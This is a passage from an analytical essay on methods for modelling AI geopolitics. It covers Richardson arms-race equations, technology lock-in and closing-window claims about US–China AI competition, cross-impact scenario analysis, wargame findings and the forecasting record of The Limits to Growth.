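
Here x and y are the two countries' arms, and k and l measure how strongly each country reacts to the other's arms. The "fatigue" terms, a and b, measure how much a country's own arms hold back further growth, and the "grievances", g and h, are constant pressures to arm. The model has one reinforcing loop, which runs through both countries, and a balancing loop within each.

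The reasoning behind Sytsma's threshold for a self-reinforcing lead applies here too. Each round of reactions is *kl*/(*ab*) times the size of the last, so the race is stable when *ab* is larger than *kl*. The next table uses invented numbers for two identical countries, with fatigue at 0.3 and grievance at 6.

| Strength of reaction (k and l) | Long-run arms of each country |
|---|---|
| 0 | 20 |
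| 0.1 | 30 |
| 0.2 | 60 |
| 0.4 | No limit, with growth approaching 10 per cent a year |

The loop exists in the last three rows but causes a runaway race only in the last. The growth rate there, 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1, is one of the system's eigenvalues. Evidence that two countries react to each other therefore does not show that their rivalry will escalate without limit. The result also depends on which countries the model includes. Smith notes that three countries can be unstable together even when every pair of them is stable. If a third identical country joins the pair whose reactions are 0.2, each country's reactions to its two rivals total 0.4, and the arms of all three grow without limit.

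Richardson compared the model with the military spending of the two European alliances from 1908 to 1914. That spending had grown exponentially, which he took as support for the model. But as in the example of AI spending, exponential growth fits several explanations, and Richardson also noted that other conflicts had begun without an arms race.

Later researchers estimated the equations directly, looking for a significant effect of one country's arms on the other's. Smith reports that most surveys of this work, including Dunne and Smith's *The Econometrics of Military Arms Races* (2007), find limited evidence of stable Richardson-type equations. Even for the United States and the Soviet Union, the results are ambiguous and depend heavily on how researchers specify the equations.

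India and Pakistan are the best case for the model. Their military spending in constant dollars showed a fairly stable pattern of action and reaction from 1962 to 1997, but the pattern seems to have broken down after that, at about the time both countries went nuclear. Sheikh and Aslam, in *Is There an Arms Race Between Pakistan and India?*, still found positive reactions on both sides for 1972 to 2010, which spans the break. Each country's own past spending held back further increases, as Richardson's fatigue terms imply. But the estimated grievance was positive for Pakistan and negative for India. Taken literally, the negative estimate would mean India had a standing goodwill towards its main rival, which suggests that the constant was capturing something other than grievance.

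### Why the evidence is weak

Much of the trouble comes from measuring the variables in the equations. Richardson never fixed what x and y stood for, so researchers have used military spending, its share of national income and numbers of warheads. Results can change with the exchange rate used to compare two budgets. One country may also get far more military capability than another from the same budget. A country's arms in one year predict its arms in the next so well that little variation is left for the rival's arms to explain.

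The coefficients are ambiguous too. An estimate of 0.3 for *a* could mean that arms exhaust the economy, that the country closes 30 per cent of the gap to its desired level each year, or that its bureaucracy is slow. All three readings fit the same equation, but each leads to different advice for a government that wants to end the race.

A result that fails to support the theory can mean that the theory is wrong or that the researcher chose the wrong measure, time lag or control variable. A result that supports it is also suspect, because a researcher can try many combinations of these choices until one confirms what they already believed. Pooling many countries supplies more data but may change the question being tested. Dunne, Perlo-Freeman and Smith (2007), in *The Demand for Military Expenditure in Developing Countries*, doubt whether it is meaningful to speak of an "arms race" in such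 data.

Some critics reject the loop itself. Smith cites Dieter Senghaas, who argued in 1990 that the history of individual weapons systems points to pressures inside each country, not reactions between countries. Others object that the countries in Richardson's model make no choices, as Fearon (2011) points out in *Arming and Arms Races*. Richardson himself described his equations as "what people would do if they did not stop to think". Real governments may think ahead. If each expects the other to match any build-up and so holds back, the data will show little reaction even though the expected reaction is what restrains them both. Weak estimates are therefore poor evidence that no loop exists, though they do give good reason to doubt any claim to know its strength.

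The same equations would be even harder to estimate for AI. Yearly figures from 2022 to 2026 give only four changes per country from which to estimate each equation's three coefficients. The India-Pakistan relation was estimated from 36 years of data and still broke down. There is more evidence for testing single links. Monthly trade records, differences between restricted and unrestricted chips, and the reasons officials gave for each new rule could show whether particular arrows belong in the diagram.

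## Testing a claim that a window is closing

A loop can be real and strong and still leave plenty of time to act. Someone who says that a window is closing is also claiming that a policy could change the long-run outcome today but not after some date. The time until that date is the *lock-in window*. Such claims usually rest on a theory that economists developed in the 1980s to explain how a small lead can become permanent.

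### How a small lead becomes permanent

In *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, Arthur (1983) imagined two new technologies, A and B, competing to replace an old one. People choose one after another, in random order, and keep what they chose. Half naturally prefer A and half prefer B. Both technologies have *increasing returns*, meaning that each adoption makes a technology more valuable to the next adopter, for instance because its makers learn from experience.

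*Path Dependence*, a survey by the economic historian Douglas Puffert, gives a numerical example of the model. Each adopter gets 10 points from the technology they prefer, A or B, and 8 from the other, plus 0.1 points for each earlier adopter of the one they choose. At first people follow their own preferences, and the lead shifts back and forth like a running tally of coin tosses. But once A is more than 20 adopters ahead, its popularity outweighs the 2-point difference, so every later adopter chooses A, even those who prefer B, and its lead can only grow.

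An observer who knows all the payoffs can predict that one technology will take the whole market, but not which one or exactly when. With these numbers, lock-in takes 441 adopters on average. If A is 10 adopters ahead, it has about a 74 per cent chance of winning.

Timing matters in the model because the subsidy needed to win back the people who prefer B grows with A's lead. It is just over 1 point when A is 30 ahead and more than 8 points when A is 100 ahead. Arthur concluded that small subsidies fail after lock-in, and that a government with a clear favourite should tilt the market at the start. With *diminishing* returns, timing matters little. Hydroelectric power, for example, gets more expensive as the best dam sites are used up, which pushes customers back towards its rivals. Two technologies can also share a market if their increasing returns level off early enough.

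Mathematicians study the same process with an urn. They start with one red ball and one black ball, draw one at random, and put it back with another of the same colour. Early draws matter most because the urn holds few balls then. If the first ball is red, the urn becomes two-thirds red, so red is more likely next time. In an urn with 50 balls of each colour, the same draw would raise the red share only to 50.5 per cent.

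In this simple urn, the shares can settle anywhere between 0 and 100 per cent. For one colour to take over, its chance of being drawn must exceed its share whenever it is ahead. Arthur, Ermoliev and Kaniovski studied urns in which the chance can depend on the share in such ways in *Limit Theorems for Proportions of Balls in a Generalized Urn Scheme* (1987). According to *The Urn of Hill, Lane and Sudderth* (2025), three groups had independently discovered this kind of urn by 1983.

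### The keyboard dispute

The best-known example is the QWERTY keyboard. David (1985), in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, traced it to Christopher Sholes, who rearranged the keys of an early typewriter to stop its typebars from jamming. At the start of the 1880s there were only about 5,000 QWERTY machines in the United States, and rival designs without the jamming problem were appearing. Then touch typing arrived, and teachers taught it on QWERTY. Offices bought machines that trained typists could use, and learners chose the keyboard they were most likely to find in an office. Typists couldn't easily change their habits, even though manufacturers could change keyboards cheaply. David dated the lock-in to the mid-1890s, which would make the window about fifteen years long.

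He also thought the market had chosen the wrong keyboard, citing US Navy experiments in which retraining typists on the later Dvorak layout paid for itself within ten days. Liebowitz and Margolis (1990), in *The Fable of the Keys*, found virtually no evidence that QWERTY was inferior. According to Puffert, they showed that the Navy experiments were dubious and cited ergonomic studies that gave Dvorak an advantage of at most 2 to 6 per cent.

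Liebowitz and Margolis's broader objection, in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, is that lock-in alone doesn't prove a market has failed. An early choice can persist without doing any harm, or can turn out badly although nobody could have known better at the time. Markets fail only if people could have recognised and reached a better outcome but didn't, and Liebowitz and Margolis doubt that this happens often.

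The prospect of lock-in gives people a reason to prevent it. In an example from *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989), technology A is worth 10 points to its first adopter and gains 0.1 with each adoption. Technology B starts at 4 but gains 0.3, so it is better in the long run. If each adopter takes whichever is better at the time, everyone chooses A. But a company that owned B could pay the first 20 adopters to choose it, at a total cost of 63 points, and recover the money from the next 21 by charging for B's growing advantage.

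Puffert replies that the company would have to know in advance that B will improve faster, which is rarely possible with a new technology. He also notes that Liebowitz and Margolis never addressed David's claim that independent typing teachers had tipped the market towards QWERTY. Railway gauge seems to be a better example of lock-in than QWERTY. George Stephenson took his gauge of 4 feet 8½ inches from the horse-drawn coal tramways near Newcastle, and it became the world's most common gauge although engineers usually favoured a broader one.

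Laboratory evidence supports the sceptics. In 2009 the economists Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan looked for lasting lock-in to an inferior product in experimental markets and found none, according to Jane Takes On History's *Battle of the Keys* (2021).

Most of this dispute is about efficiency, which matters less in geopolitics. If American and Chinese AI systems were equally good, Washington and Beijing would still care which of them the world used. Puffert makes a similar point about companies competing to set a standard. But the argument about foresight applies to geopolitics too. A government that sees a rival's lead becoming permanent has a strong reason to act before it does, so an analyst who assumes that this government will do nothing may wrongly conclude that a window is closing.

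### The timing test

To test whether a window is closing, the analyst applies an intervention of the same size to a model at successive dates and lets each run continue until the outcome settles. The window ends at the last date on which the intervention changes the long-run outcome. If the size varied, the test would mix the effect of waiting with the effect of a larger or smaller intervention.

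The window may have no closing date. In the export-control example, with the gains used earlier, the loops settle on their own, so tightening controls has the same long-run effect whether Washington acts this year or in ten years.

Here is an invented case that does have a window. Two blocs sell AI systems to the rest of the world, and the leader has a share *s* of the market. Every year a fraction *k* of customers replace their systems. Each of them asks three randomly chosen customers what they use and copies the majority. If the leader's share is 60 per cent, the majority uses its system 64.8 per cent of the time, so its share rises. In general the share changes at the rate

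ds/dt = k · s(1 − s)(2s − 1)

The leader eventually takes the whole market if its share is above the tipping point of 50 per cent, and the rival does if the leader's share is below it. Suppose the leader starts at 60 per cent, half of all customers replace their systems each year (*k* = 0.5), and the rival can win an extra 20 per cent of the market once, perhaps with a subsidised offer.

| Year of the push | Leader's share before | Leader's share after | Long-run winner |
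|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60.0% | 40.0% | Rival |
| 1 | 62.7% | 42.7% | Rival |
| 2 | 65.9% | 45.9% | Rival |
| 3 | 69.8% | 49.8% | Rival |
| 4 | 74.3% | 54.3% | Leader |
| 5 | 79.0% | 59.0% | Leader |

The push works as long as the leader's share is below 70 per cent. To find the exact date, we can integrate the equation. The time it takes to go from one share to another is

(1/k) × ln[F(later share) / F(earlier share)], where F(s) = (2s − 1)² / (s(1 − s))

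F is 0.167 at a share of 60 per cent and 0.762 at 70 per cent. The natural logarithm of their ratio is 1.52, so the window lasts 1.52/*k* years, or about 3 years here.

For some time, the rival would find it hard to tell whether it had acted early enough. After a push in year 3, the leader eventually loses, but its share takes more than 16 years to fall to 40 per cent. A push in year 4 is too late to change the winner, yet the leader needs about seven and a half years to regain the share it lost. If the rival only wants to delay the leader, acting after the window has closed can still be worthwhile.

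The length of the window depends heavily on the assumptions. In the next table, each row changes one of them.

| Assumption | Push works while the leader is below | Length of window |
|---|---|---|
| Original case | 70% | 3.0 years |
| A quarter of customers choose each year | 70% | 6.1 years |
| Push of 30% | 80% | 5.2 years |
| Push of 10% | 60% | None |
| Tipping point at 45% | 65% | 1.2 years |
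| Tipping point at 55% | 75% | 6.2 years |

An analyst could estimate how often customers replace their systems from sales records, and the size of the push from a budget. The tipping point is much harder to observe, and moving it by 5 percentage points in either direction makes the window as short as 1.2 years or as long as 6.2. A claim that a window will close in three years therefore depends on a quite precise estimate of the tipping point.

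### Two published windows

*The Compute Coalition*, a June 2026 paper from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a US think tank, says in its subtitle that democracies "have a narrow window to pull ahead" in building AI data centres. The paper calls for faster permits and grid connections and for cooperation among democracies (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026). A month earlier, the AI company Anthropic, which competes with the Chinese companies it wants to restrict, argued in *2028* (2026) that the United States could lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months over China by tightening chip controls and stopping Chinese developers from copying American models. It added that this window "will not necessarily remain open for long".

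| | Carnegie paper | Anthropic paper |
|---|---|---|
| What reinforces a lead | Early data centres allow better models, which bring in customers, revenue and better research tools | More chips allow more experiments and better algorithms, and the resulting models help build their successors |
| What erodes it | Grid limits, permits and local opposition in the US; state investment in China; fast construction in the Gulf | Smuggled chips, use of data centres outside China, and training on the outputs of American models |
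| How long the window lasts | Not stated | Not stated |
| What would count against the claim | Countries that speed up late attract data centres as easily as those that did so early | The same measures produce the same lasting lead when Washington adopts them years later |

These papers describe a leader with limited time to secure its lead, whereas the challenger in the invented case had limited time to break one. For the papers' claim to hold, the present lead must be too weak to sustain itself, and the proposed policies must be able to make it self-sustaining now but not later. Neither paper specifies how large a lead must be to sustain itself.

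Phillips-Robins and colleagues support their argument with a financial model of a 100-megawatt data centre in ten countries. They estimate that a one-year delay would cost an American data centre about $550 million, or 5.5 per cent of its lifetime value. That is a good reason to hurry, but it doesn't show that a window is closing. The model discounts future money at about 6 per cent a year, and at that rate postponing any stream of profits by a year reduces its value by 5.7 per cent. Discounting alone would therefore produce a loss of about this size, and by that logic a delay in 2036 would cost as much as one in 2026. They also describe a loop in which early data centres lead to better models and more customers, but the method they set out has no equation for it.

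Some of their results are evidence against lock-in. The United States ranks second among the ten countries, but a one-year delay would drop it to fifth. If India built a year faster, it would rise from fifth to second. Phillips-Robins and colleagues see this sensitivity as a reason to act quickly, but it also means that a country that is behind can catch up by issuing permits faster. Computing equipment accounts for about 80 per cent of the investment in a data centre, and in the model companies replace the chips every four years, so much of the investment could move elsewhere within a few years. Power connections and skilled staff would be harder to move. China isn't one of the ten countries, so the model can't show whether democracies are about to lose their lead over it.

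A late reform would test the claim. In the model, starting up a data centre takes 42 months in Germany and 24 in the United States. If Germany cut its time to 24 months in 2030 and developers came as readily as they would have in 2026, the window would not have closed. If they instead stayed away because their customers, staff and suppliers had settled elsewhere, the claim would look much stronger.

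Anthropic presents two scenarios for 2028. In one, Washington adopts a set of measures now and the United States leads China by 12 to 24 months. In the other, it doesn't adopt them and the lead is only a few months. Comparing the two scenarios can support the case for the measures, but not the claim that time is running out. For that, Anthropic would need a third scenario in which Washington adopts the same measures in 2027 or 2028 and they no longer work.

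An argument that the window is closing would also have to explain why the measures would become weaker. Anthropic cites an analysis which found that Huawei will produce only 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and 2 per cent in 2027. If China is falling further behind in chips, controls on foreign chips should hurt it at least as much in 2028 as they do now. The paper's best reason for urgency is that AI increasingly helps to build better AI. A Chinese company that was close to the frontier when this process accelerated might be able to keep up without more American chips or models. The window would then be closing, but how long it stayed open would depend on how much AI speeds up AI research, which Anthropic doesn't estimate.

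### Deadlines and short-lived leads

A deadline can create urgency without lock-in. Suppose, with invented numbers, that American developers would pull 6 months further ahead each year if nobody copied them, and that Chinese developers close the gap at a yearly rate equal to its current size. A larger lead leaves more to copy, so the gap settles at 6 months, where the two rates are equal. If new controls halve the catch-up rate for a gap of any given size, the gap gradually rises towards 12 months.

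| Controls begin | Lead in mid-2028 | Lead in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2026 | 9.8 months | 12 months |
| Mid-2027 | 8.4 months | 12 months |
| Mid-2028 | 6.0 months | 12 months |

The long-run outcome is the same in every row, so this model has no lock-in window. If Washington later lifted the controls, the lead would shrink back towards 6 months. Waiting matters only if something decisive happens in 2028. Anthropic expects "transformative" AI to have arrived by then, so its argument may be better read as a claim about a deadline. The company also rejects the idea of a race with a finish line and describes an ongoing contest for advantage, which fits a lead that needs constant maintenance better than one a country can lock in.

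ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition* disputes the assumption that the decisive actions will all fall within the next two years. It notes that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted in January 2025 that transformative AI would arrive in 2026 or 2027. Sixteen months later, the company's date was 2028. Revising a forecast is reasonable, and a late arrival doesn't mean the technology won't arrive. But if the predicted date moves back about as fast as time passes, nobody can ever observe that it was wrong. Anthropic could fix this by stating in advance which capabilities it expects by the end of 2028 and what it would conclude if they hadn't appeared.

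Observers could also distinguish a self-reinforcing lead from one that copying limits. In the copying model, the lead grows by 3.8 months in the first two years after the controls begin, but by only 1.4 months in the next two. If the lead reinforced itself, it would grow faster in the second period, even if Washington didn't tighten the controls again.

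## From one graph to a set of scenarios, and the forecasting record

A graph describes one system, but scenario analysts want several futures to compare. To get them, they can search for sets of conditions that support one another, vary the strengths of the links, or redraw the links.

### Combinations that hold together

In 2001 the German researcher Wolfgang Weimer-Jehle developed a method of searching for such conditions, called cross-impact balances. Each factor can be in one of a few states. US export controls, for example, can be loose or tight. Experts score how each state of one factor affects each state of another, from −3 (strongly hinders) to +3 (strongly promotes). The scores below are invented to represent the views of an analyst who expects export controls to backfire.

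| From ↓ to → | Controls loose | Controls tight | China far behind | China close behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controls loose | | | +1 | −1 |
| Controls tight | | | −2 | +2 |
| China far behind | +2 | −2 | | |
| China close behind | −3 | +3 | | |

A push towards one state is a push away from the other, so the two scores in each row add up to zero. *Properties of Cross-Impact Balance Analysis* (Weimer-Jehle, 2009) recommends this but doesn't require it.

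A combination is consistent if no factor receives a higher score for some other state than for the one it is in:

Σ<sub>i</sub> C<sub>ij</sub>(z<sub>i</sub>, z<sub>j</sub>) ≥ Σ<sub>i</sub> C<sub>ij</sub>(z<sub>i</sub>, l), for every factor j and every state l

Here z<sub>i</sub> is the state of factor i in the combination, and C<sub>ij</sub>(k, l) is the score from state k of factor i to state l of factor j. With two factors, each sum has one term.

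| Combination | Score for this state of controls (alternative) | Score for this state of China (alternative) | Consistent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tight, close behind | +3 (−3) | +2 (−2) | Yes |
| Loose, far behind | +2 (−2) | +1 (−1) | Yes |
| Tight, far behind | −2 (+2) | −2 (+2) | No |
| Loose, close behind | −3 (+3) | −1 (+1) | No |

The first analyst's loop is reinforcing, and two of the four combinations survive. Now suppose a second analyst expects the controls to work and reverses the signs in the first two rows of the scoring table. The loop becomes balancing, and no combination survives, because tight controls push China far behind, which leads Washington to loosen them, which lets China catch up, which leads Washington to tighten them again. The method therefore produces no scenarios, although a policy that alternates between tight and loose is possible. If the second analyst adds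 a neutral middle state to each factor, one of the nine combinations survives, with moderate controls and a middling gap. So the number of scenarios depends partly on how the analyst divides up the factors.

Real studies are much larger. *Socio-technical energy scenarios* (Weimer-Jehle, Vögele and colleagues, 2020) describes a typical analysis as having 10 to 20 factors with two to four states each. This gives thousands to billions of combinations, few of which pass the consistency test. Among the energy studies it reviews, those using the method worked with between 3 and 1,725 scenarios, and the team with 1,725 described only four in detail. Most users probably hope for three to six clearly different scenarios, and *Cross-Impact Balances (CIB) for Scenario Analysis* (Weimer-Jehle, 2023) calls that result "not atypical".

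| Example | Combinations | Consistent |
|---|---|---|
| Opinions among five acquaintances (Weimer-Jehle, 2009) | 243 | 2 |
| An imaginary country, for teaching (Weimer-Jehle, 2023) | 486 | 10 |
| Global systems in 2040 (Cascade Institute, 2026) | 4,050,000 | 11 |

The tiny share of survivors follows mostly from arithmetic, so it is weak evidence that the method has found something special. If the scores are random, any given state of a five-state factor has a one-in-five chance of scoring highest. Multiplying these chances across all the factors gives the chance that a given combination survives, which is one divided by the number of combinations. Random scores without ties would therefore leave one survivor on average, whether there were 243 combinations or four million.

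The third example is the Polycrisis Core Model, which the Cascade Institute, a Canadian research centre, built from 1,832 expert judgements on 11 factors, including world order, conflict and the rollout of information technology. Homer-Dixon (2026) argues in *Polycrisis Core Model, v3.0* that equation-based models need precise measurements and so tend to neglect social processes, whereas this method can use an expert's rough sense that one thing makes another more likely.

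The software also takes each inconsistent combination and changes its states step by step until it becomes consistent. A scenario's *weight* is the number of combinations that end at it. A world of illiberal democracies and rival blocs has a weight of about 1.67 million, a general collapse that the team calls "Mad Max" has 688,000, and the "Hope Attractor", with strong democracies and low violence, has 52,000.

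Homer-Dixon, Lawrence and colleagues (2025), in *Polycrisis Core Model*, an account of an earlier version, call the consistent scenarios "the world's most probable futures". That doesn't follow. The weights count millions of hypothetical starting points equally, but the real world has only one. They also depend on the rule for changing the states. As Weimer-Jehle shows, all the usual rules lead to the same consistent scenarios but can give them different weights. The 2025 version changed all the inconsistent states at once, and the Hope Attractor drew in only about 10,000 combinations. The 2026 version changes one factor at a time and allows only shifts that the team considers possible. (The team may have revised some of the scores as well.)

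Another problem is that the scores in this model express the team's confidence that an influence exists and, like edge weights, don't measure its size. A zero can mean that there is no influence, that influences cancel out, or that nobody knows. Homer-Dixon and colleagues believe that the errors are mostly unbiased and will tend to cancel out. They also acknowledge that the team's values affect its judgements, and they plan to publish the matrix so that others can enter their own judgements. Weimer-Jehle lists as one of the method's limits that it studies people's mental models rather than reality itself.

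The method is more convincing as a check on existing stories. Schweizer and Kriegler (2012), in *Improving environmental change research with systematic techniques for qualitative scenarios*, applied it to the storylines behind the UN climate panel's emissions scenarios. They found that the four main storylines varied widely in consistency and that the published set had too few futures with very carbon-intensive growth. A team writing scenarios of AI rivalry could find similar gaps, but a consistent combination describes a situation that has settled, and a rivalry that is still escalating may not have.

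### Thousands of runs and rival structures

Exploratory modelling, a term Steven Bankes of RAND introduced in 1993, takes a model that a computer can run and varies everything the analyst is unsure of. The computer runs the model thousands of times with different parameter values, then does the same with rival versions that contain different links. Sytsma's random draws of feedback strengths, described earlier, are an example that keeps one basic structure.

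Analysts then use *scenario discovery* to find what the runs with bad outcomes have in common. In the version Benjamin Bryant and Robert Lempert described in 2010, an algorithm trims thin slices off the parameter ranges until the remaining "box" contains mostly bad runs. The analyst judges a box by its *density*, the share of runs inside it that end badly, and its *coverage*, the share of all bad runs that fall inside it. A box defined by fewer conditions is easier to describe.

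In the export-control example, the bad outcome for Washington is that controls raise Chinese capability. This happens when *ab* is larger than *d*, where *a* is the effect of controls on investment, *b* is the effect of investment on capability, and *d* is the loss of capability from denial. Each is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. In the rival structure, Washington also restricts chip-making machines, which halves the effect of investment on capability.

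| Conditions | Density, original structure | Coverage, original structure | Density, rival structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 100% | 12.5% |
| *a* and *b* above 0.4, *d* below 0.6 | 76% | 66% | 41% |
| *a* and *b* above 0.5, *d* below 0.5 | 93% | 47% | 56% |

The narrowest box describes a scenario in which Beijing responds to controls with heavy investment, its factories turn the money into useful chips, and its developers get by without foreign ones. In this scenario, the controls backfire in 93 per cent of the runs with the original structure, but that share falls to 56 per cent when machines are restricted. More than half of the backfires also fall outside the box. Varying only the weights would not have shown how much the result depends on the machines.

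As with the random weights, these percentages depend on the ranges the analyst chose. The conditions are more useful because officials can check them. Long before they know whether the policy has failed, officials can use trade records and factory output to see whether Chinese investment is producing usable chips.

### Breaking stories into claims

Most AI scenarios are long essays, and two of them can reach different endings because of an assumption that neither author highlights. Causal Power, a project the Compact Institute announced in August 2026, aims to find these assumptions. It breaks scenarios such as *AI 2027* and *Gradual Disempowerment* into *atomic claims* and links the claims into causal pathways. Each claim is small enough that a person can assign it a probability without accepting any other claim.

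For example, the project divides "humans remain in the loop" into five claims: that a human has a place in the chain of decisions, receives the information needed to judge a decision, has time to act, has the authority to refuse, and can refuse with some effect. Splitting the phrase makes it easier to see how it could fail. If each claim had a 90 per cent chance of being true and they were independent, there would be only a 59 per cent chance that all five were true.

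The project then looks for *cruxes*, the claims at which scenarios diverge. For example, it identifies "Defensive AI becomes stronger than offensive AI over time" as the claim where *AI as Normal Technology* and *Gradual Disempowerment* begin to diverge. It also distinguishes a *world model*, which is a structure of causal pathways, from a scenario, which changes a parameter such as a date within that structure. Settling a disagreement between two essays about structure takes a different kind of evidence than settling one only about timing.

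Finally, the project rewrites claims as questions that forecasters can answer and later score. "AI can replace most human workers" becomes the question of whether, before 2030, an AI system will complete more than 80 per cent of a named set of tasks that take human experts over a week. The project uses Radiant, a tool from the forecasting platform Metaculus, to link the claims to forecasts.

The new question has a clear answer, but that answer may not settle the old question, because an AI system could pass the test while companies kept their staff for legal or practical reasons. Most such questions are also about a node, while the disagreement is often about an arrow. To test the arrow from controls to Chinese investment, forecasters could estimate investment in 2029 if Washington tightens the controls and again if it doesn't. The difference between the estimates would show how strong they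 think the link is. But only one condition will come true, so only one of the forecasts can be scored.

The project's founders warn that any such model will be incomplete, with some links missing or too general, and that a tidy set of pathways can suggest more certainty than the evidence supports. They add that someone has to judge when to stop splitting claims and how to word them so they can be compared across scenarios. The approach had no forecasting record as of August 2026, when the founders were still planning to develop their first four or five world models with the scenarios' authors and attach forecasts to them.

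### What players do that the map omits

Splitting existing stories can only reveal links that their authors thought of. Players trying to win a role-play game look for any available move, and some of those moves may correspond to links missing from a map.

*Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) reports on 43 games of *Intelligence Rising* held between September 2020 and July 2024. There are usually four teams, two playing governments and two playing technology companies. Each turn, a team chooses up to two policy actions in its own words and divides its research effort among the technologies on a predefined tree. It can keep either choice secret. All teams commit to their choices before learning what the others have done, and a facilitator decides the outcome. A typical game had 8 to 12 players, and at least 39 of the games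 included people working in or training for AI development or governance.

Several patterns recurred, and each suggests a link that the four-node export-control example lacks.

| What happened in games | Missing link |
|---|---|
| Teams with strong cyber forces stole research from the leader, sometimes on the last turn | Gap in cyber power → rival's capability |
| The team in second place attacked to stop the leader from reaching the most advanced AI | Leader's capability → risk of attack |
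| China blockaded Taiwan, which slowed American research | Chinese military pressure → US chip supply |
| Governments that acted early on safety later turned to other goals | Early safety policy → later attention to safety (negative) |

In many games one bloc led in AI research and the other in cyber power, so the leader's progress gave its rival more to steal. An analyst who left out this balancing link would overestimate how long a lead could last.

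Players rarely agreed to slow down or to develop the most advanced AI jointly, and when they did, at least one party usually broke the agreement in secret. The best results came when players recognised the problem early, built trust over years of game time and agreed on strict verification. Even then, a dice roll typically decided whether the AI was safe.

The value of these patterns as evidence about the world depends on whether the players or the rules produced them. Gruetzemacher and colleagues designed the game so that companies race ahead unless governments act in advance, which makes the finding that governments fall behind partly an assumption. The attacks on leaders also come partly from the rules, because teams have victory conditions that reward winning. But nobody told players on the Chinese government and company teams to act as one, and they still often spent most of their turns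 at the same table. That behavior came from the players, though it may show only how the participants, who were mostly British and American, imagine China.

The evidence is also informal. Three facilitators, who helped create the game and co-wrote the paper, drew on their memories and on written forms covering 17 of the 43 games. They had compared notes over the years, so their impressions are not independent. They report that things happened "often" or "in most games" without counting them. The games are a good source of candidate links, but each link needs the tests described earlier before an analyst gives it a weight.

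### Fifty years of *The Limits to Growth*

The best-known test of a feedback model's predictions is *The Limits to Growth*, the 1972 book by Donella Meadows, Dennis Meadows and their colleagues at MIT. Their model, World3, succeeded the Forrester model discussed in the first section. In its "standard run", industry and population grow until resources run short, and both then decline steeply in the twenty-first century. Other runs assumed more resources, better technology or deliberate limits on growth.

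Three later studies compared the model with data.

| Study | What it did | What it found |
|---|---|---|
| Graham Turner, 2008 | Compared three runs with data for 1970 to 2000 | The standard run fitted best |
| Gaya Herrington, 2021 | Compared four runs with newer data | The runs with doubled resources and with better technology fitted best |
| Arjuna Nebel and colleagues, 2023 | Adjusted the model's parameters to fit the data | The same rise and collapse, with most peaks higher and a few years later |

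Supporters take this as a remarkable record for a model from 1972. Few forecasts stay close to the data for decades, and the recalibrated model still produces a collapse. If the collapse had depended on a few badly chosen numbers, correcting them could have removed it.

The critics' best reply is that the data so far come almost entirely from the period in which all the runs show growth. The runs differ mainly after that, and Herrington herself noted that the differences between them were often not yet large. A model of endless growth would also have matched much of the data. The best-fitting run changed between 2008 and 2021, and of the two runs Herrington found closest, one ends in collapse and the other in a milder decline after growth stops.

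Recalibration can't settle the dispute, because data used to adjust a model can't also test it independently. One of Barlas's epidemic models, discussed earlier, matched the past after this kind of adjustment even though its feedback structure was wrong. A University of Sussex team also criticised World3's structure in 1973, arguing that the collapse could be postponed or avoided if technology kept improving the supply of resources and the control of pollution.

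How accurate World3's pollution forecast looks also depends on the data used to test it. The model has a single variable for long-lasting pollution, which nobody measures directly. Turner used carbon dioxide as a substitute, and Herrington used carbon dioxide and plastic production, both of which have risen. The essay *Magical systems thinking*, cited in the first section, used the death rate from air pollution, which has fallen.

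The dispute may not last much longer, because the collapse in the recalibrated model begins within about a decade. If world industrial output and food production per person were still rising steadily in the late 2030s, that version would be wrong. If they had fallen, investigators would still need to check whether the causes were those in the model, since a war or a pandemic could have the same effect.

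### Vivid stories and probabilities

A model that fails to predict can still help people think, but detailed scenarios can also make people's probability judgements worse. Each added detail makes a scenario more convincing, even though it lowers the chance that the whole scenario will come true. If the 11 states in a Polycrisis scenario were independent and each had an 80 per cent chance of occurring, the chance of all 11 occurring would be less than 9 per cent. That chance would be higher if the states made one another more likely, but it could never exceed the chance of the least likely state.

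Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman tested this with professional forecasters in 1982. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations in 1983. Another estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland *and* the two powers would break off relations that year. The second can't be more likely than the first, but its average estimate was 0.47 per cent, compared with 0.14 per cent for the first. The invasion supplied a cause for the break in relations, much as an arrow in a diagram does.

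In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Philip Tetlock reported a similar effect in scenario exercises with political experts. When the experts imagined in detail how various futures could come about, for example in Canada if Quebec tried to secede, they raised the probability of one future after another, and their probabilities for mutually exclusive outcomes added up to well over 100 per cent. Open-minded experts, who were generally the better forecasters, were more susceptible than those committed to one big idea, apparently because they found more of the stories believable.

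A team that produces five scenarios of AI rivalry can guard against this by assigning all five and "none of these" probabilities that add up to 100 per cent. Before it reads the stories, it can also estimate how often similar events have happened.

Research in clinical psychology that Paul Meehl began in the 1950s found that simple formulas tended to predict what would happen to patients or offenders better than experts' judgement did. Supporters of formal scenario methods sometimes draw an analogy with this work, as Vanessa Schweizer does in a comparison that Weimer-Jehle cites. But psychologists could check their formulas against thousands of known outcomes. Nobody has done the same for the scores in a cross-impact matrix of world politics, and Meehl's result gives no reason to trust a formula with untested inputs.

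There is no known controlled evidence that drawing a causal map makes forecasts more accurate. The closest result comes from the Good Judgment Project, a US government-funded forecasting tournament team that Tetlock helped to lead. The project randomly assigned some volunteers to training in probabilistic reasoning, which included starting from the frequency of similar past events but did not require drawing causal loops. These volunteers forecast world events more accurately than untrained ones.

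A direct test would be fairly cheap. Researchers could give several hundred forecasters the same background reading on export controls, ask a random half to draw a causal map, have the others spend the same time taking notes, and score both groups' forecasts on questions that resolve within a year.

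## Maps and models of AI geopolitics built so far

Five recent models apply these methods to AI geopolitics: two causal-loop diagrams, a simulation, a set of differential equations, and an argument in prose. They differ on what drives the rivalry, and have so far been checked only lightly.

### Computing capacity as national power

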